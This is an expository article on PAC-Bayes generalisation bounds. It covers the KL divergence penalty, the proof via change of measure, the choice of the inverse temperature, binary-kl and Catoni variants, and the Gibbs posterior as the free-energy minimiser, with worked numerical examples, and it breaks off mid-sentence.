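# PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds with data-dependent priors, and the free-energy form of the bound

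## The setting: randomised predictors, training loss and the KL divergence

A PAC-Bayes bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that gives an upper limit on a learned predictor's loss on new data, using only quantities computable from the training data. It applies to randomised predictors. The learning algorithm returns a probability distribution over sets of weights instead of a single set, and draws from it for each prediction. The bound adds the average loss on the training data to a penalty, which grows as the learned distribution moves away from a reference distribution called the prior. Researchers use such bounds to certify neural networks without a separate test set and to design training methods that minimise the bound itself. This minimisation leads to the free energy of statistical physics.

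PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability over the draw of the training data, the predictor is close to right. The notion goes back to Leslie Valiant's work of 1984. *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) applied it to Bayesian methods. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1999), first published as a conference paper in 1998, then gave general theorems. McAllester wanted designers to be able to express their expectations about a task in a prior, as Bayesian statisticians do, and still have a guarantee if those expectations turn out wrong.

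### Training loss and true risk

Suppose that examples are pairs (x, y), say an image and its label, and that they come independently from an unknown distribution D. The training sample S holds n of them. A predictor h turns x into a guess, and a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 scores the guess against y. In classification the usual loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is an error rate. Two averages matter:

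L(h) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ ℓ(h(x), y) ]  (the true risk)

L̂(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)  (the training loss, or empirical risk)

The difference L(h) − L̂(h) is the generalisation gap. Only L̂ is observable, so the theory uses it to bound L. This assumes that new examples come from the same distribution D as the old ones. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives an example that these bounds don't cover, in which a language model learns from the Wall Street Journal and is then applied to tweets.

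Even with D unchanged, a low training loss proves little by itself. The best-known demonstration comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one. Nothing was left to learn about the relation between image and label. They then trained ordinary networks on the scrambled data with the same settings as before. These are the accuracies, in per cent, without data augmentation or weight decay:

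| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100.0 / 85.75 | 100.0 / 9.78 |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 100.0 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100.0 / 52.39 | 100.0 / 10.48 |

Training accuracy is nearly the same in all six runs, but test accuracy ranges from 86% down to about 10%, the level of random guessing with ten classes. The Inception network's training loss is zero whether the labels are true or random, but its generalisation gap is 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones.

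In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 convolutional networks from different random starting weights on the same random labelling of CIFAR-10. By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on, while their accuracy stayed near chance. So the networks' answers on the training images were determined by the training data, but their answers on other images depended on the random starting weights. With true labels, disagreement stayed low on both sets.

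### One predictor, fixed in advance

Training loss is a perfectly good estimate of true risk in one situation, namely when somebody chose h without looking at S. From the point of view of such an h, as Seldin puts the argument, a fresh example is no different from a training example, since either could have landed in the sample. The average of L̂(h) over possible samples is then exactly L(h). Hoeffding's inequality adds how far a single sample is likely to stray from that average. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives it in the form that learning theory needs, and the steps are short:

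1. For independent losses in [0,1] and any t > 0, Hoeffding's lemma gives E_S[ exp(tn(L(h) − L̂(h))) ] ≤ exp(nt²/8).
2. Markov's inequality (a non-negative variable exceeds a with probability at most its mean divided by a) turns this into Pr[ L(h) − L̂(h) > s ] ≤ exp(nt²/8 − nts).
3. The right side is smallest at t = 4s, where it equals exp(−2ns²).

Setting exp(−2ns²) equal to a chosen failure probability δ and solving for s, one gets that with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

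L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.0055. For the network that memorised random labels, the formula would give an error rate of at most 0.6%, but the true rate is 90%. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a predictor chosen because it fits the sample, as this network was. Had someone fixed the same network before drawing the random labels, its training error would also have been near 90%.

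Seldin compares the problem to choosing an archer for a competition by a single trial shot each. Any one archer's shot is a fair sample of that archer's skill, but the best shot out of a large field is not, because among enough poor archers somebody will hit the bullseye by luck. Seldin's second example quantifies the error. The task is to predict from a student's ID whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the sample holds n draws from them, and the candidate rules are all 2²ⁿ ways of assigning "even" or "odd" to the IDs. Some candidate always has zero training loss. But at least half of the students are missing from the sample, and the chosen rule does no better than chance on them, so its expected error is at least 1/4.

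### Many predictors, with weights

The standard repair is to demand that the inequality hold for all candidates at once, since it then holds for whichever one the training algorithm picks. For a countable set of candidates this takes one further idea. Assign each predictor h a weight P(h) ≥ 0 before seeing the data, with the weights summing to 1, and allow h to violate its own inequality with probability P(h)δ instead of δ. The chance that any inequality fails is at most the sum of these shares (the union bound), and the shares sum to δ. Putting P(h)δ in place of δ in Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every h simultaneously,

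L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) ).

McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, calls this perhaps the simplest example of a PAC-Bayesian theorem. The weights P are the simplest form of prior, and ln(1/P(h)) is the penalty for choosing h. A predictor with a weight of one in a million has a penalty of 13.8, which at n = 50,000 raises the margin from 0.55 to 1.3 percentage points. Equal weights on M candidates give each a penalty of ln M. In the birthday example that is 2n ln 2, so the margin is at least √(ln 2), or 0.83, however many students there are. A guarantee of at most 83% error on a yes-or-no question is useless, as it should be, because the sample contains no information about the missing students.

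The proof needs no connection between P and the data distribution. A designer whose weights favour the wrong predictors gets a loose bound, never a false one. What the proof does need is that the weights are in place before the sample arrives. Otherwise one could wait for training to finish, give the winning network a weight of 1, pay ln 1 = 0, and arrive back at the absurd 0.6%. The share P(h)δ limits how often h fails over repeated draws of the sample, and it cannot do so if the share itself moves with the sample. (There are ways to let a prior use data and keep a valid guarantee, but each one has to account for this dependence.)

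Prior weights also bear on a dispute about what the random-label experiments mean. Zhang and colleagues argued that their results rule out several classical explanations of generalisation, including the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, which measure how rich a set of labellings the whole class of predictors can fit. A class that can fit noise gets the worst possible value on such measures, whatever the actual labels. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that no rethinking was necessary, because the weighted bound is decades old and depends on the chosen predictor's prior weight and training loss, with no penalty on the class as a whole. Wilson is right on this narrower point, since two networks of the same architecture, both with zero training loss, can have very different bounds if one has a much larger prior weight. Whether realistic networks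 have prior weights large enough to give useful bounds has to be calculated.

Wilson's recipe fixes a coding scheme in advance and gives more weight to predictors with shorter descriptions. If the stored file of h takes C bits, then ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C. For the Inception network from the table, with its 1,649,402 parameters stored at 32 bits each, this limit is about 36.6 million. With 50,000 examples, the margin is then roughly 19, which gives an error rate of at most 1,900%. A bound that is no better than the largest possible loss is called vacuous. To bring the margin below 100%, one would have to compress the network to about 18 kilobytes.

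### Randomised predictors, priors and posteriors

The weighted bound breaks down for predictors with real-valued parameters. A continuous distribution gives every single weight vector probability zero, and ln(1/0) is infinite. PAC-Bayes theory avoids this by changing the object of the guarantee from one predictor to a distribution Q over predictors. To make a prediction, one draws h from Q and uses it; for the next prediction one draws again. A neural network that adds fresh Gaussian noise to its weights before every answer is a randomised predictor of this sort. Its true risk and training loss are averages over the draw:

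L(Q) = E_{h∼Q}[ L(h) ],  L̂(Q) = E_{h∼Q}[ L̂(h) ].

A randomised predictor differs from one that takes a vote among all the predictors. Alquier calls the latter an aggregated predictor, and its risk need not equal L(Q).

Randomising can tighten the guarantee as well as make it possible. Suppose M predictors carry equal prior weight and K of them fit the data about equally well. Putting all of Q on one predictor gives a KL divergence of ln M. Spreading Q evenly over all K reduces it to ln(M/K), because the data are used only to select the group, not a single member of it. McAllester noted this gain for mixtures of decision trees, where exponentially many trees can have similar training error.

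The literature calls P the prior and Q the posterior, terms that have stricter meanings in Bayesian statistics, where they originate. A Bayesian prior describes how plausible each hypothesis is before the data are seen, and Bayes' rule then determines the posterior as the normalised product of the prior and the likelihood of the data. A PAC-Bayes posterior can be any distribution chosen after seeing the data, including one produced by Bayes' rule or by gradient descent with some noise added at the end. The bound holds for all choices of Q at once, as Shawe-Taylor (2023) stresses in *Statistical Learning Theory for Modern Machine Learning*. It also holds for every data distribution and requires no model of how the labels arise.

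The prior's meaning changes just as much. Guedj (2019), in *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning*, describes it as a way to structure the set of predictors. It might favour predictors that are sparse or need little storage, even if nobody believes they are more likely to be true. McLatchie (2025), in *Prior choice in PAC Bayes*, treats the prior as a tool for tightening the bound and considers whether P expresses a belief more or less irrelevant to the mathematics. The prior can be chosen this freely because a misleading one only increases the penalty, rather than distorting the conclusions as it would in Bayesian inference.

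### The KL divergence

For a general Q, the price ln(1/P(h)) gives way to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Q to P,

KL(Q‖P) = E_{h∼Q}[ ln( Q(h) / P(h) ) ],

where Q(h) and P(h) are probabilities in the countable case and densities in the continuous one. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when Q = P. It is infinite if Q gives positive probability to a set of predictors that P rules out. If Q puts everything on a single h in a countable class, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)), and the old price returns. The order of the arguments matters, since KL(P‖Q) is in general a different number.

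For neural networks the usual choice is a pair of Gaussians with the same covariance. Let P have mean w₀ and Q mean w, both with variance σ² in every direction. A draw from Q is w + σz, with z standard normal noise, and at that point the log ratio of the densities is

( ‖w − w₀ + σz‖² − ‖σz‖² ) / (2σ²) = ( ‖w − w₀‖² + 2σ (w − w₀)·z ) / (2σ²).

The term with z averages to zero, which leaves

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²).

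With a general shared covariance matrix Σ the same calculation gives ½ (w − w₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w₀).

For example, if a model has two weights, a prior centred at (0, 0), a posterior centred at (0.3, 0.4) and σ = 0.1, the squared distance between the centres is 0.25 and the divergence is 0.25/0.02 = 12.5 nats. The general theorem replaces the earlier ln(1/P(h)) with this divergence, which is divided by roughly 2n under a square root. With n = 1,000, the margin is about 0.08, ignoring some smaller terms. Doubling σ cuts the divergence to 3.1 nats and the margin to 0.04, but it also doubles the noise in the predictor's weights, which usually raises the training loss.

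Each weight that training moves by one σ adds half a nat to the divergence, and in a large network these contributions add up. If all 1,649,402 weights of the Inception network moved that far, the divergence would be some 825,000 nats, and at n = 50,000 the margin would be 2.9, which makes the bound vacuous again. For a long time the only non-vacuous values for neural networks were for toy models with two hidden units. Then Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, searched for a Q that made the bound itself small and got non-vacuous values for randomised networks with millions of parameters and only tens of thousands of training examples. According to Wilson, researchers have since obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models with billions of parameters.

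The Gaussian formula also shows how strongly the divergence depends on the prior's centre. In the two-weight example, moving the centre from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.3) reduces the divergence from 12.5 nats to 0.5 without changing the predictor. Good centres lie close to the weights that training reaches, and the obvious way to find one is to look at the data.

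## The PAC-Bayes theorem and its proof, step by step

Whether the prior's centre may come from the data depends on one step in the proof of the general theorem. Suppose that someone chooses a prior P, a number β > 0 and a failure probability δ before the sample arrives. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S, every posterior Q satisfies

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / β + β/(8n).

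This is the linear bound. The literature calls β the inverse temperature, after its counterpart in physics. It sets the weight of the KL divergence relative to the training loss, with each nat of divergence adding 1/β to the bound. A larger β reduces this contribution but raises the last term. Alquier starts from this version of the theorem because its proof, with small changes, yields almost all the others.

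### The variational identity

The proof needs a way to pass from averages under Q, which depends on the data, to averages under P, which does not. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, provides one in the form of an exact identity. Let r be any bounded function on the set of predictors, write E_P for the average over predictors drawn from P, and let P_r be the prior reweighted by exp(−r):

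P_r(h) = P(h) exp(−r(h)) / E_P[exp(−r)].

Then, for every Q whose divergence from P is finite,

−ln E_P[exp(−r)] = E_Q[r] + KL(Q‖P) − KL(Q‖P_r).

To prove it, divide Q(h) by P_r(h) and take logarithms:

ln( Q(h)/P_r(h) ) = ln( Q(h)/P(h) ) + r(h) + ln E_P[exp(−r)].

Averaging under Q turns the left side into KL(Q‖P_r) and the first two terms on the right into KL(Q‖P) and E_Q[r]. The last term is constant, so it does not change. Rearranging gives the identity.

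We can check the identity by hand with two predictors, A and B. Give each a prior weight of 1/2, and let r be 0 for A and ln 3 for B. The left side is −ln(2/3), or 0.405, and the reweighted prior gives A a weight of 3/4. If Q puts all its weight on A, the right side is 0 + 0.693 − 0.288. If Q equals the prior, it is 0.549 + 0 − 0.144. Both come to 0.405 because the left side does not depend on Q.

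A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping KL(Q‖P_r) leaves an inequality. With r = −f it reads

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(f)].

This change-of-measure inequality holds for every Q, with equality when Q is the reweighted prior. The equality case also gives the posterior that minimises the bound. According to Alquier, the formula goes back to Kullback for finite sets, and Donsker and Varadhan proved the general case.

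### The proof

Let f(h) = β(L(h) − L̂(h)), the generalisation gap of h multiplied by β. The proof first controls f for one predictor, then for the prior, then for every posterior.

1. **Hoeffding's lemma.** Fix one predictor h. The losses of h on the n training examples are independent and lie in [0,1], so the lemma, with t = β/n, gives E_S[exp(f(h))] ≤ exp(β²/(8n)).
2. **Average over the prior.** The limit is the same for every h, so it also holds on average: E_P E_S[exp(f)] ≤ exp(β²/(8n)).
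3. **Exchange the averages.** Fubini's theorem allows the two averages to change places: E_S E_P[exp(f)] ≤ exp(β²/(8n)).
4. **Markov's inequality.** The inner average E_P[exp(f)] is now a non-negative number that depends only on the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ it is at most 1/δ times its mean, so that ln E_P[exp(f)] ≤ β²/(8n) + ln(1/δ).
5. **Change of measure.** On any sample where this holds, every Q satisfies β(L(Q) − L̂(Q)) ≤ KL(Q‖P) + β²/(8n) + ln(1/δ). Dividing by β gives the theorem.

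Only the exchange in step 3 needs the prior to be independent of the sample. Hoeffding's lemma concerns one fixed predictor and does not involve P. Markov's inequality holds for any non-negative random quantity, and the change of measure holds for each sample separately, whatever P is. But if P depended on S, we could not move the average over P outside the average over S, and the prior could favour exactly those predictors whose error on this sample is low by chance.

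The posterior Q appears only in the last step. By then, the only random quantity left to control is E_P[exp(f)]. If it is small, the inequality holds for every Q with no further probabilistic argument. We can therefore compute the bound for a thousand posteriors and keep the best, without correcting for the number we tried. Catoni makes the same point by taking the supremum over all Q inside the average over samples.

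### What the KL divergence measures

If Q = P, the divergence is zero and the bound reduces to Hoeffding's inequality for a randomised predictor fixed in advance. If the class is countable and Q puts all its mass on one h, the divergence equals the penalty in the weighted union bound. Between these extremes, the divergence measures how far Q, chosen using the data, is from P.

Catoni makes this precise by averaging over samples. Let Q̄ be the average of the posteriors that the algorithm would produce over all possible samples. Then

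E_S[KL(Q‖P)] = E_S[KL(Q‖Q̄)] + KL(Q̄‖P).

The term E_S[KL(Q‖Q̄)] is the mutual information between the sample and the predictor drawn from Q, which measures how much information the predictor contains about that sample. No choice of prior can reduce it. The other term is zero if P = Q̄, but computing Q̄ requires knowing the data distribution.

The identity also shows that discarding KL(Q‖P*) in the change of measure adds exactly KL(Q‖P*)/β to the bound. Here P* is the prior reweighted by exp(βL − βL̂), which favours predictors that do well on the sample and badly on new data. In the random-label experiment, every predictor has a true risk of 0.9, so the factor exp(βL) is the same for all of them and cancels. A posterior proportional to P exp(−βL̂) then equals P*, and the step adds nothing to the bound. With true labels, a posterior concentrated on predictors with low true risk can be far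 from P*. In that case the bound overstates the gap, because it must also hold when training finds the predictors that overfit most.

### The choice of β

For a given Q, the two terms containing β have their smallest sum at β = √(8n(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))), where they add up to

√( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / (2n) ).

The proof doesn't justify substituting this value into the theorem to eliminate β, because the best β depends on KL(Q‖P), and therefore on the sample. For each β, the bound fails on a set of samples with probability at most δ, and this set varies with β. If we choose β after seeing the data, we need the sample to lie outside all of these sets, but the theorem limits the probability of only one set at a time.

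The problem does not arise for a predictor fixed in advance, because the penalty then contains only n and δ. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) optimises the parameter freely for this reason. Nor does the problem arise with M candidates of equal prior weight, since KL(Q‖P) is at most ln M, and β = √(8n ln(M/δ)) gives the same margin as the ordinary union bound. Bounds on the average over samples also avoid the problem, since E_S[KL(Q‖P)] is a fixed number. They give E_S[L(Q) − L̂(Q)] ≤ √(E_S[KL(Q‖P)]/(2n)).

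The mistake is easy to make elsewhere, and it has appeared in print. In *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023) point to two papers that extended the theorem to subgaussian losses, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Hellström and Durisi (2020) and Guedj and Pujol (2021) both optimised the parameter after seeing the data. Hellström and Durisi published a correction in 2021.

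The usual remedy is a union bound over a list of m candidate values of β. The bound for each candidate may fail with probability δ/m, so ln(1/δ) becomes ln(m/δ), and one may use whichever candidate gives the smallest bound. For example, take a randomised network with n = 60,000 training examples (the size of the MNIST training set of handwritten digits), a training loss of 0.02, a divergence from the prior of 3,000 nats, and δ = 0.05. The best β is about 38,000 and gives a bound of 0.178. The bound would be 0.195 with β = 60,000 and 0.341 with β = 10,000. Only 116 powers of 1.1 lie between 1 and 60,000, so a union bound over them adds ln 116, or 4.75 nats. One of these powers is within 5% of the best β, and the margin over the training loss rises from 0.1582 to at most 0.1585. For any such geometric list, the added term ln m grows only like ln ln n.

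### The binary-kl bound and the square-root bound

Hoeffding's lemma allows each loss to vary as much as a fair coin flip, which has a variance of 0.25. Errors that occur 10% of the time have a variance of only 0.09. A sharper theorem takes this into account by measuring the distance between training loss and true risk differently. For two numbers p and q between 0 and 1, let

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ),

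which is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved a first version of the binary-kl bound in 2001, and Andreas Maurer improved it in 2004. In Maurer's form, for n ≥ 8 and with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

kl( L̂(Q) ‖ L(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The proof follows the same path with f(h) = n kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)), and it needs a replacement for Hoeffding's lemma. With a loss of 0 or 1, the chance of k errors in n examples is C(n,k) L(h)ᵏ (1 − L(h))ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) counts the ways to choose k of the n examples. For such a sample, exp(f(h)) equals (k/n)ᵏ (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ divided by L(h)ᵏ (1 − L(h))ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two makes the unknown L(h) cancel, and so

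E_S[exp(f(h))] = Σₖ C(n,k) (k/n)ᵏ (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

a number that is the same for every predictor. Maurer showed that it is at most 2√n and that the limit also covers losses between 0 and 1. The exchange of averages, Markov's inequality and the change of measure then go through as before and give a limit on the average of kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) under Q. Since kl is convex, kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) is no larger than this average. As Alquier recounts, Pascal Germain and colleagues noticed in 2009 that the argument works for any convex function of training loss and true risk, so long as one can control its exponential average.

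The binary-kl bound has no β to choose, but the true risk appears inside kl, so we have to solve an equation to bound it. Let K be the right side of the binary-kl bound and p the training loss. As q increases from p towards 1, kl(p‖q) increases from zero without limit, so it equals K at exactly one value of q, which is the bound on the true risk. No formula for this value exists, but a computer can find it by repeatedly halving the interval from p to 1 and keeping the half that contains it. Twenty rounds locate it to within one millionth.

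In the MNIST-sized example, ln(2√n/δ) is 9.19, so K = 3,009.19/60,000 = 0.05015. The divergence kl(0.02‖q) is 0.0495 at q = 0.098, slightly below K, and 0.0513 at q = 0.100, slightly above it. It equals K at about q = 0.0987, so the network's error rate on new data is at most 9.9%.

Pinsker's inequality, kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(q − p)², gives a formula in exchange for some accuracy. Applied to the binary-kl bound, it yields the square-root bound:

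L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √( ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / (2n) ).

This formula differs from the one the forbidden optimisation of β would have given only by an extra ln(2√n), which is 6.2 nats here. The extra term lets it hold for all Q at once. It bounds the error rate at 17.8%, nearly twice the value from the numerical inverse. McAllester's original constants are slightly worse, with ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8 added to the divergence and 2n − 1 in the denominator, and give 17.9%.

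The difference is greatest when the training loss is zero. Then kl(0‖q) = −ln(1 − q), so the inverse has an explicit formula and the bound becomes L(Q) ≤ 1 − exp(−K), whose right-hand side is at most K. If the divergence stays fixed as n grows, this bound shrinks roughly like 1/n, whereas the square-root bound shrinks like 1/√n. Alquier considers this important for neural networks because they often classify their training data perfectly.

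### A bound that holds for every β

A β can return to the binary-kl bound without the old restriction. The starting point is a theorem of Catoni's for a β fixed in advance. With a loss of 0 or 1, the exponential average of the training loss has an exact value,

E_S[exp(−βL̂(h))] = ( 1 − L(h)(1 − exp(−β/n)) )ⁿ,

and Catoni uses it where the linear bound uses Hoeffding's lemma. The result is

L(Q) ≤ ( 1 − exp( −( βL̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / n ) ) / ( 1 − exp(−β/n) ).

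Catoni's method can give a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality even for a single predictor fixed before seeing the data. If the predictor makes 200 mistakes on 1,000 examples and δ = 0.01, Catoni's method bounds its true error rate by 24.0%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 24.8%.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues proved that the formula holds for all β > 0 simultaneously if one replaces ln(1/δ) by ln(ξ/δ), with a factor ξ between √n and 2 + √(2n). At n = 60,000 this costs at most 5.9 nats. Their proof applies the variational identity once more, this time to the two coins. It gives

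kl(p‖q) = max over c of { −cp − ln( 1 − q(1 − exp(−c)) ) },

and c = β/n turns each expression in the braces into Catoni's bound for one β. The binary-kl bound limits the maximum, and therefore all of these expressions on the same set of lucky samples. No new chance of failure arises from trying them all.

We can now choose β after training, or adjust Q and β in turn until the bound stops falling. At the best β, the formula equals the numerical inverse of kl, apart from small differences in the logarithmic term. In the running example this β is about 101,000, well above the 38,000 that suits the linear bound. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues warn that finding the overall best β is tedious because the bound is not convex in β.

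### A single predictor drawn from Q

So far the guarantee has been about L(Q), the average over draws. A user who draws one network from Q and keeps it may want a statement about that network. An average true risk of at most 0.1 still permits one draw in five to have a true risk of 0.5. The single-draw version closes this gap. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the draw of h from Q,

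L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + ( ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ) / β + β/(8n).

The log ratio of densities at h takes the place of its average, the KL divergence. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, state the two versions side by side, for a general function f, and call this one disintegrated. Its proof leaves the original one after the exchange of averages. Instead of changing measure with the variational identity, one rewrites the prior average directly:

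E_P[exp(f)] ≥ E_Q[ exp( f(h) − ln(Q(h)/P(h)) ) ].

This turns the bound on E_S E_P[exp(f)] into a bound on an average over pairs (S, h), and applying Markov's inequality over these pairs gives the result.

The penalty for one draw is usually close to the KL divergence. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the log ratio has mean KL(Q‖P) and standard deviation √(2KL(Q‖P)). If the divergence is 3,000 nats, the standard deviation is about 77, so 95% of draws have a penalty within roughly 5% of the mean.

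But the single-draw guarantee doesn't cover all posteriors at once. The rule that turns a sample into Q must be fixed in advance, because the probability in the bound is now over the draw of h as well as the sample. A user who draws ten networks and keeps the one with the lowest training loss has changed the distribution of h, so the bound for one draw from Q no longer applies.

### Recent tightenings

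Much recent work is on formulas that approximate the inverse of kl more closely than the square root does. The latest are in *Advances in PAC-Bayesian certification of deep neural networks* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernandez and Shawe-Taylor, 2026). An earlier version, *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025), proves two new lower bounds on kl and solves each for the true risk. The table compares the resulting formulas with older ones at K = 0.05015, the value from the running example, for three levels of training loss p.

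| Upper limit on L(Q) | p = 0 | p = 0.02 | p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p + √(K/2), the square-root bound | 0.158 | 0.178 | 0.458 |
| p + 2K + √(2pK), from 2013 | 0.100 | 0.165 | 0.574 |
| (√(p + K/2) + √(K/2))², from 2019 | 0.100 | 0.137 | 0.531 |
| (√(p + K(1−p)/2) + √(K(1−p)/2))² | 0.100 | 0.135 | 0.484 |
| p + K + √(2pK) | 0.050 | 0.115 | 0.524 |
| Numerical inverse of kl | 0.049 | 0.099 | 0.455 |

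The formula p + K + √(2pK) is the best of the explicit ones at low training loss. At p = 0.02, it closes about four fifths of the gap between the square-root bound and the exact inverse. García-Pérez and colleagues present it as new, but Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues had already proved it with a slightly smaller logarithmic term. The formula with the factors 1 − p improves on the 2019 formula at every training loss above zero. At p = 0.30, neither beats the old square-root bound, which is within 0.004 of the exact inverse. The choice of formula doesn't matter much for a certificate computed after training, since the numerical inverse is always at least as good and takes a fraction of a second to compute.

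The formulas matter more when training minimises the bound itself. García-Pérez and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 600 units on MNIST by minimising different bounds on a smooth substitute for the error rate. The certified error rate was 42.5% with the formula from 2019, 33.5% with p + K + √(2pK), and 35.6% when training followed the gradient of the binary-kl bound. After they added a weight on the divergence and tuned it, all three objectives reached 31.5%. The formulas had evidently given different results because they weigh divergence against training loss differently. In the linear bound, β sets this weighting.

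On CIFAR-10, their best certificate was an error rate of 73.8%, for a four-layer network with 9,946 parameters and a prior that uses no data. Guessing gives an error rate of 90%. A network with 315,722 parameters had a certificate of 75.8%, and they report that even larger models gave vacuous bounds.

Other authors have changed different parts of the theorem. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance between posterior and prior, and removes the term ln(2√n)/n when the prior is uniform. At n = 60,000 that term is 0.0001, so removing it makes a negligible difference compared with a K of 0.05, though it can matter in small samples. Liu, Fan and Gündüz derive bounds from a new family of change-of-measure inequalities in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026).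 In May 2026 they corrected a mistake in the proof of their PAC-Bayes bound.

Replacing kl with another function would probably improve the bound very little. Alquier reports that no convex function seems to give a smaller bound on average than kl, apart from the ln(2√n) term. In the running example, the divergence accounts for 3,000 of the 3,009 nats in the numerator of K. If a better prior reduced the divergence to 300 nats, the bound for the same network would fall from 9.9% to 3.8%.

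## Minimising the bound: how the free-energy form is derived

Even with an unchanged prior, we can still choose the posterior. The linear bound holds for every Q at once, so we may look for the Q that makes it smallest. With β and P fixed in advance, only two of its terms depend on Q:

L̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/β.

Moving Q towards predictors that fit the sample lowers the training loss but raises the divergence from the prior. The Q that best balances the two has an explicit formula.

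### The minimiser

Dziugaite and Roy (2018), in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound*, derive it from Catoni's variational identity, with r = βL̂. Define

Z = E_P[ exp(−βL̂(h)) ],  G(h) = P(h) exp(−βL̂(h)) / Z.

Z is the partition function, and G is the Gibbs posterior. It reweights the prior by a factor that falls exponentially with training loss. After division by β, the identity becomes

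L̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/β = −(1/β) ln Z + KL(Q‖G)/β.

On the right, only KL(Q‖G) depends on Q. It is never negative and is zero only at Q = G, so the Gibbs posterior is the unique minimiser. The smallest value, −(1/β) ln Z, is the free energy. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample,

L(G) ≤ −(1/β) ln Z + ln(1/δ)/β + β/(8n).

For the Gibbs posterior, an equality holds even for each predictor separately. Taking the logarithm of G(h)/P(h) and rearranging gives

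L̂(h) + (1/β) ln( G(h)/P(h) ) = −(1/β) ln Z

for every h. A recent paper on models of dynamical systems, *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems* (2026), averages this equation under G to obtain the free energy. Before any averaging, its left side is the part of the single-draw bound that depends on h. So one predictor drawn from G and kept has the same guarantee as the average over draws, as Catoni points out. If the draw has a high training loss, its log density ratio is lower by just enough to compensate.

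The Gibbs posterior also minimises other PAC-Bayes bounds. Catoni's bound for a fixed β increases with βL̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P), so it has the same minimiser. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (2025) calls it a classic result that a Gibbs posterior with a suitable β minimises McAllester's square-root bound. This holds because the square root is the minimum over β of a penalty linear in KL(Q‖P). Minimising the square-root bound over Q is therefore the same as minimising an expression linear in L̂(Q) and KL(Q‖P) over both Q and β, and at the best β the best Q is a Gibbs posterior. Here β may depend on the sample, because the square-root bound holds for all Q at once.

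### A two-level example

Suppose that a prior puts a mass of 10⁻⁶ on predictors with zero training loss and the rest on predictors with a training loss of 0.5. Let n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Then

Z = 10⁻⁶ + (1 − 10⁻⁶) exp(−β/2).

If β is around 1,000, the second term is far too small to matter, and −ln Z = ln 10⁶ = 13.8. The Gibbs posterior is then practically the prior restricted to predictors without training errors. One could sample from it by drawing from the prior until such a predictor turns up, after a million attempts on average. Its training loss is zero and its divergence from the prior is 13.8 nats. Adding ln(1/δ) = 3.0, we get the bound

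16.8/β + β/80,000,

which is smallest at β = √(80,000 × 16.8), or about 1,160, where it equals 0.029.

This value of β depends on the mass 10⁻⁶, which is known only after seeing the sample, so we again need a list of β values chosen in advance. Using the 97 powers of 1.1 between 1 and 10,000 adds a penalty of ln 97, or 4.6 nats. The best β on the list is 1,272, and the bound rises to 0.033. Fixing β = 1,000 before seeing the data would have given a bound of 0.029 without a list.

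Other versions of the theorem give the following limits on the true risk in this example:

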